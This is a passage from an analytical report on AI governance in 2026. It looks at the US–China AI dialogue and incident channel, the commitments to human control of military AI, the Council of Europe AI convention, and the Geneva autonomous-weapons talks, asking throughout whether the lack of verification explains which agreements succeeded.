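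Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments then confirmed the plan. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November and a channel for incidents. The ministry said it respected the American choice of words, but its own spokesman kept saying "artificial intelligence".

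The two governments differed on which meeting was their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had already taken place within the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), while the US administration scheduled the inaugural talks for November.

The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked several American specialists what the channel would need to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The governments would then have to agree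 on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and hire technical staff to handle the reports.

Triolo expects a typical trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

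An incident channel does not provide verification, because each government decides what to report and nobody checks for omissions. It could still produce a little evidence about honesty. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, American investigators might trace it and see whether Beijing had warned them. If an accident stayed inside a Chinese laboratory, they would have no evidence of their own to compare with Beijing's reports. Beijing would face the same difficulty with American accidents.

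A useful warning about an escaped agent might give away secrets, such as what the model can do, how it got out and which defences failed. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect such information. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies even to an arrangement without inspectors.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went slightly further, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Agreeing on how to test models would help prepare for verifying a ban on dangerous abilities, but exchanging methods does not mean that either country would test the other's models.

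Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects the September results were close to the most the two countries could agree on. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

### A promise in Shenzhen without a check

The November meeting between Trump and Xi produced a bigger promise but no more detail about compliance. Trump announced on 20 November that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

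Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Xinhua news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary made the same general point and mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

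The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Inspectors would need different evidence in each case. Approval of an operation might leave a signed order at headquarters, while approval of every strike would require records from individual weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Even complete records might then mislead inspectors, because they would show human approval of decisions that the machine had largely made.

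Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work in practice. Two months after Sacks dismissed AI commitments with China because nobody could verify them, Bessent presented an unverified one as a major achievement. The administration could defend both positions, since Bessent said that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition". If so, verification mattered to Washington mainly for limits that might make the United States lose its lead.

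The public accounts of the meetings from May to November mention neither a proposal to inspect data centres, training runs or military systems nor a refusal of one. One side may have raised the subject privately. Foster's 1963 admission about the American quota also came in a private conversation, and the equivalent records from 2026 are not public.

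## AI agreements reached and missed by the end of 2026

The promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen followed an earlier one by Joe Biden and Xi, who met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, had opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a plan for two more years of work, but no decision on whether the result would be binding.

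The three cases are a rough test of whether governments fail to agree on AI limits because they cannot verify them. If so, agreements that need little verification should succeed, agreements that need a lot should fail, and the governments that held out should have cited verification as a problem. The outcomes roughly fit this prediction, but the governments' stated objections do not.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

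The commitment is one sentence in the White House account of the Lima meeting, on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account contained the same point. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the news was that China had joined them.

The statement is political and not legally binding. It does not define human control, and the two leaders set up no monitoring. A national security exception would be unnecessary because the promise concerns only national security. The Shenzhen understanding later extended the idea to other military decisions.

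Checking it would be extremely intrusive. Inspectors would have to trace how a launch order travels from a leader to a missile and examine the software along the way, which a nuclear power would be very reluctant to show a rival. Neither government publicly asked for such inspections.

The two leaders could do without checks because, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, neither country would gain much by cheating. A president who let a machine decide on nuclear war might save a few minutes but would give up his own say. Still, there is some temptation to automate. The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, that would have let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. Because those officers were human, the system might have satisfied the 2024 wording. A warning system that told a president he had six minutes to respond to an attack that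 only the software had detected might also satisfy it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Biden administration, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Its rules bind only states that ratify it, and it takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. By the spring of 2025 it had more than a dozen signatories and no ratifications.

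Parties to the convention must make sure that the AI systems their public bodies use are consistent with human rights and democracy. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules directly or choose other measures. This was a compromise because the United States and some of its allies had wanted to leave companies out.

The convention does not ban any use of AI outright. Each party must consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it judges incompatible with human rights, so a government that runs a mass-surveillance system would decide for itself whether to ban it.

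Monitoring is light, with no foreign inspections. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. It must also have an independent domestic oversight body. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. Most research on unreleased systems is also exempt. National defence falls outside the convention because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already keeps defence out of its work. The negotiators chose to add the national security exception, which lets states exempt the systems that outsiders would have found hardest to check. They may have foreseen that difficulty, or their governments may simply not have wanted human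 rights rules for their intelligence agencies.

### What 128 states agreed about autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts was assigned to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the group had adopted a text on 4 September 2026.

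The experts had struggled for years to define autonomous weapons. In a session covered by a United Nations machine transcript, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the outcome. A system counts as an autonomous weapon if it can choose and attack targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. This holds even if an operator tells it to look for a category of target, such as tanks, and lets it pick among them. This definition is easier to check than one based on intent, because an examiner can more easily test what a weapon does, though later software updates remain a problem.

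The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, would bar armies from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Armies should be able to deactivate the weapons in good time, and should restrict the area, duration and number of attacks. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, with no provision for outsiders to inspect weapons. The draft encourages governments to exchange their review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and companies' proprietary information.

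The September version was weaker. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, shows Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretting that the experts had dropped references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to strike a target. The only check on these weapons that needs no new technology depends on the records that make this possible, so the experts had removed something verification relies on, apparently without debating verification. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine had reported in September that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and took out a requirement that a person check targets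 preselected by AI before a strike.

The December draft said that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. This was the rule that most needed inspectors, because verifying it would have required access to factories and arsenals, whereas a ban on use can sometimes be judged from what happens on a battlefield. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

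No speaker at the preparatory meeting proposed or opposed inspections. In the transcript, the French delegate lists "verification measures" among the report's contents. No other speaker mentioned such measures, so he may have meant tests that a state runs on its own weapons, or the transcription software may have garbled the interpreter's words.

Türkiye came closest to raising the matter. Just before the experts adopted their report, its delegate stated for the record that nobody should read it as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Judging by other delegates' descriptions, the report contained no such requirement. Türkiye also objected to any step towards a binding treaty, whatever its provisions on access.

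### The November conference

The experts' report went to the review conference that the parties hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a mandate to finish a new protocol within a year. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews, a Turkish outlet.

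In a working paper (ICRC, 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had set out its proposed ban on weapons that target people. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate also wanted to restore the ban on unpredictable weapons. The delegate argued that states should settle the open questions in negotiations and not use them as a reason for delay, and stressed that the experts' mandate was over.

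In September, Russia's delegate had said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, because the existing law of war already applied. He thought these weapons could reduce the harm from attacks, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

The American delegate was more conciliatory, praising the experts' text but saying that the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies, almost certainly several years with more sessions in each. The delegate also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they comply, as a "transparency measure". That was the closest any large military power came to proposing a check. In November, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Guardian report, the Americans wanted a five-year process, which a Human Rights Watch adviser rejected, saying that states can agree a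 treaty in 15 months. The Americans also pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of weapons in Shenzhen, but would not support a binding treaty.

Opposition to binding law went beyond the United States, Russia and Israel. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a political document, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet that also drew on the Guardian. France's position may have been softer, because its delegate had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations. RBC-Ukraine reported that China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. That support may have committed China to little, because in 2018 it described the weapons it had in mind so narrowly that they included only systems nobody could switch off once they had started.

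The conference nearly failed over procedure. Russia demanded limits on the participation of the European Union and non-governmental organisations, and its objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Delegates never got to review how states were implementing the convention. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on the Saturday, following hours of argument over a few words, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

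Some delegations refused the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thoeni, told reporters, so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak. English-language reports mostly give the word as "elaborate". The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the result should take, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but told the Los Angeles Times and other media that the glass was half full or half empty. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

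*CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, says that Russia, the United States and Israel held out at the conference mainly because they did not want the future instrument on autonomous weapons to be binding.

### The cases side by side

The autonomous-weapons talks take up two rows in this table because the experts dealt separately with using the weapons and with making them. "Proposed" refers to public proposals.

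| Case | What it would forbid | What checking would need | Was that checking proposed? | Objection raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine | Access to launch procedures and command software | No | None known | Agreed, without legal force |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Nothing outright; each state decides which uses to ban | Access to the systems of public bodies and companies | Only self-reporting and national oversight | Coverage of private companies | Agreed; binding on states that ratify it |
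| Use of autonomous weapons | Use that breaks the law of war; supporters also wanted a ban on targeting people | Combat records and the software in each weapon | No; the United States suggested voluntary exchanges | New binding rules are unnecessary or premature | Two more years of work, legal form undecided |
| Making and stockpiling autonomous weapons | Possession of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Access to factories, arsenals and weapon designs | No | "Shall" implies a treaty | Dropped in September 2026 |

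Verification needs partly match the outcomes in the table, but the two agreements that succeeded also required the least of their parties. Governments that sign a rule they were going to follow anyway will not worry much about inspectors. A ban on autonomous weapons would have made armies give up weapons they were already using or developing, which explains both why it would need strict checks and why those armies opposed it.

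### Refusing the limit or expecting the check to fail

One explanation is that verification never came up because the talks broke down before reaching it. The objectors in Geneva rejected binding rules as such, and there is no point in designing inspections for a rule that governments refuse to adopt. This explanation is supported by the fact that the American delegate did not argue that rules on autonomous weapons would fail to catch cheats. American diplomats had a precedent for that argument, since Mahley had rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly on those grounds, and the technical evidence was stronger for autonomous weapons. Sacks was also telling television viewers, in the same month as the preparatory meeting, that nobody could verify a Chinese commitment on AI.

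The binding rules on offer also did not provide for inspections. A government could have signed them and kept all its secrets, so fear of intrusive inspections does not easily explain a refusal to sign.

The other explanation is that governments never raised verification because they had privately concluded that it would fail or intrude too much. A binding rule that nobody can check may be the worst outcome for a state that expects to obey it while its enemies cheat. Such a state would oppose binding law, and its diplomats could say, more politely, that existing law is sufficient. This explains why states refused a rule that came without inspections, but only if they feared undetected cheating rather than inspectors. Türkiye's reservation and the allowance for proprietary information in the December draft show that at least some delegations were thinking about access to secrets before anyone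 asked for it.

The history of the same convention counts against this second explanation. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no inspectors, yet the United States, Russia and Israel all joined. They were evidently willing to accept an unverified ban on a weapon they cared little about keeping. The comparison is imperfect, because such lasers would leave soldiers with recognisable eye injuries, while a drone strike leaves the same crater whether the drone or a pilot chose the target.

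Delegates may also have been silent about inspection because the convention belongs to the law of war, in which states forbid certain ways of fighting and judge each other afterwards by what happened. Inspection comes from the separate tradition of nuclear and chemical treaties, so delegates to a law-of-war conference might not mention it, whatever their governments thought of it.

That makes the silence weak evidence. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that governments did not want the limit and that they had privately judged inspection hopeless. She guesses that delegates would say nothing about inspection 90 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent of the time in the second. After observing the silence, she should put the chance of the first explanation at 60 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.5). These figures are invented, but the shift would be modest for any observer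 who thinks delegates there seldom discuss inspection.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The instructions governments sent to their delegations would be the best evidence of whether verification was left out deliberately. If defence ministries studied ways of checking autonomous weapons and advised against them before the talks, the omission was deliberate. If no such study exists, the question probably never came up. These papers may stay secret for decades, as those from the 1963 test-ban talks did.

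A concrete offer could show sooner whether access to military records is part of why the United States and Russia object to a ban. The experts will meet again in 2027, and a supporter of the ban could propose that armies seal records of autonomous attacks and open them to an agreed panel some years after a war. If the two countries argued about how long to wait or which details to black out, access would be at least part of their objection. If they answered that existing law was enough, as Russia did in September, better checks would be unlikely to change their position.

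Supporters could also take the issue to another forum. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, as a possibility, according to Anews. States frustrated with consensus also changed forums to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, without the United States or Russia. A treaty reached this way would show what supporters wanted when nobody was obstructing them. If they too left out inspectors, the silence on inspections in Geneva would have more to do with usual practice in the law of war than with the objectors' fears. The main argument against this route, which Singapore's delegate made in September, is that a treaty without the states most capable of building the weapons would hardly be effective.

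Three sets of talks are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they differ in subject, members and legal form as well as in how much checking they required. The only one to stall may still produce a treaty in 2028. The talks also did not cover the proposals for which verification matters most. By late November 2026, no government had publicly proposed a cap on training runs or a ban on automated AI research, although the Global Call for AI Red Lines had wanted an agreement by the end of the year. If officials considered such a proposal and dropped it because they saw no way to check compliance, the lack of verification would have prevented an agreement without leaving a failed negotiation to study.
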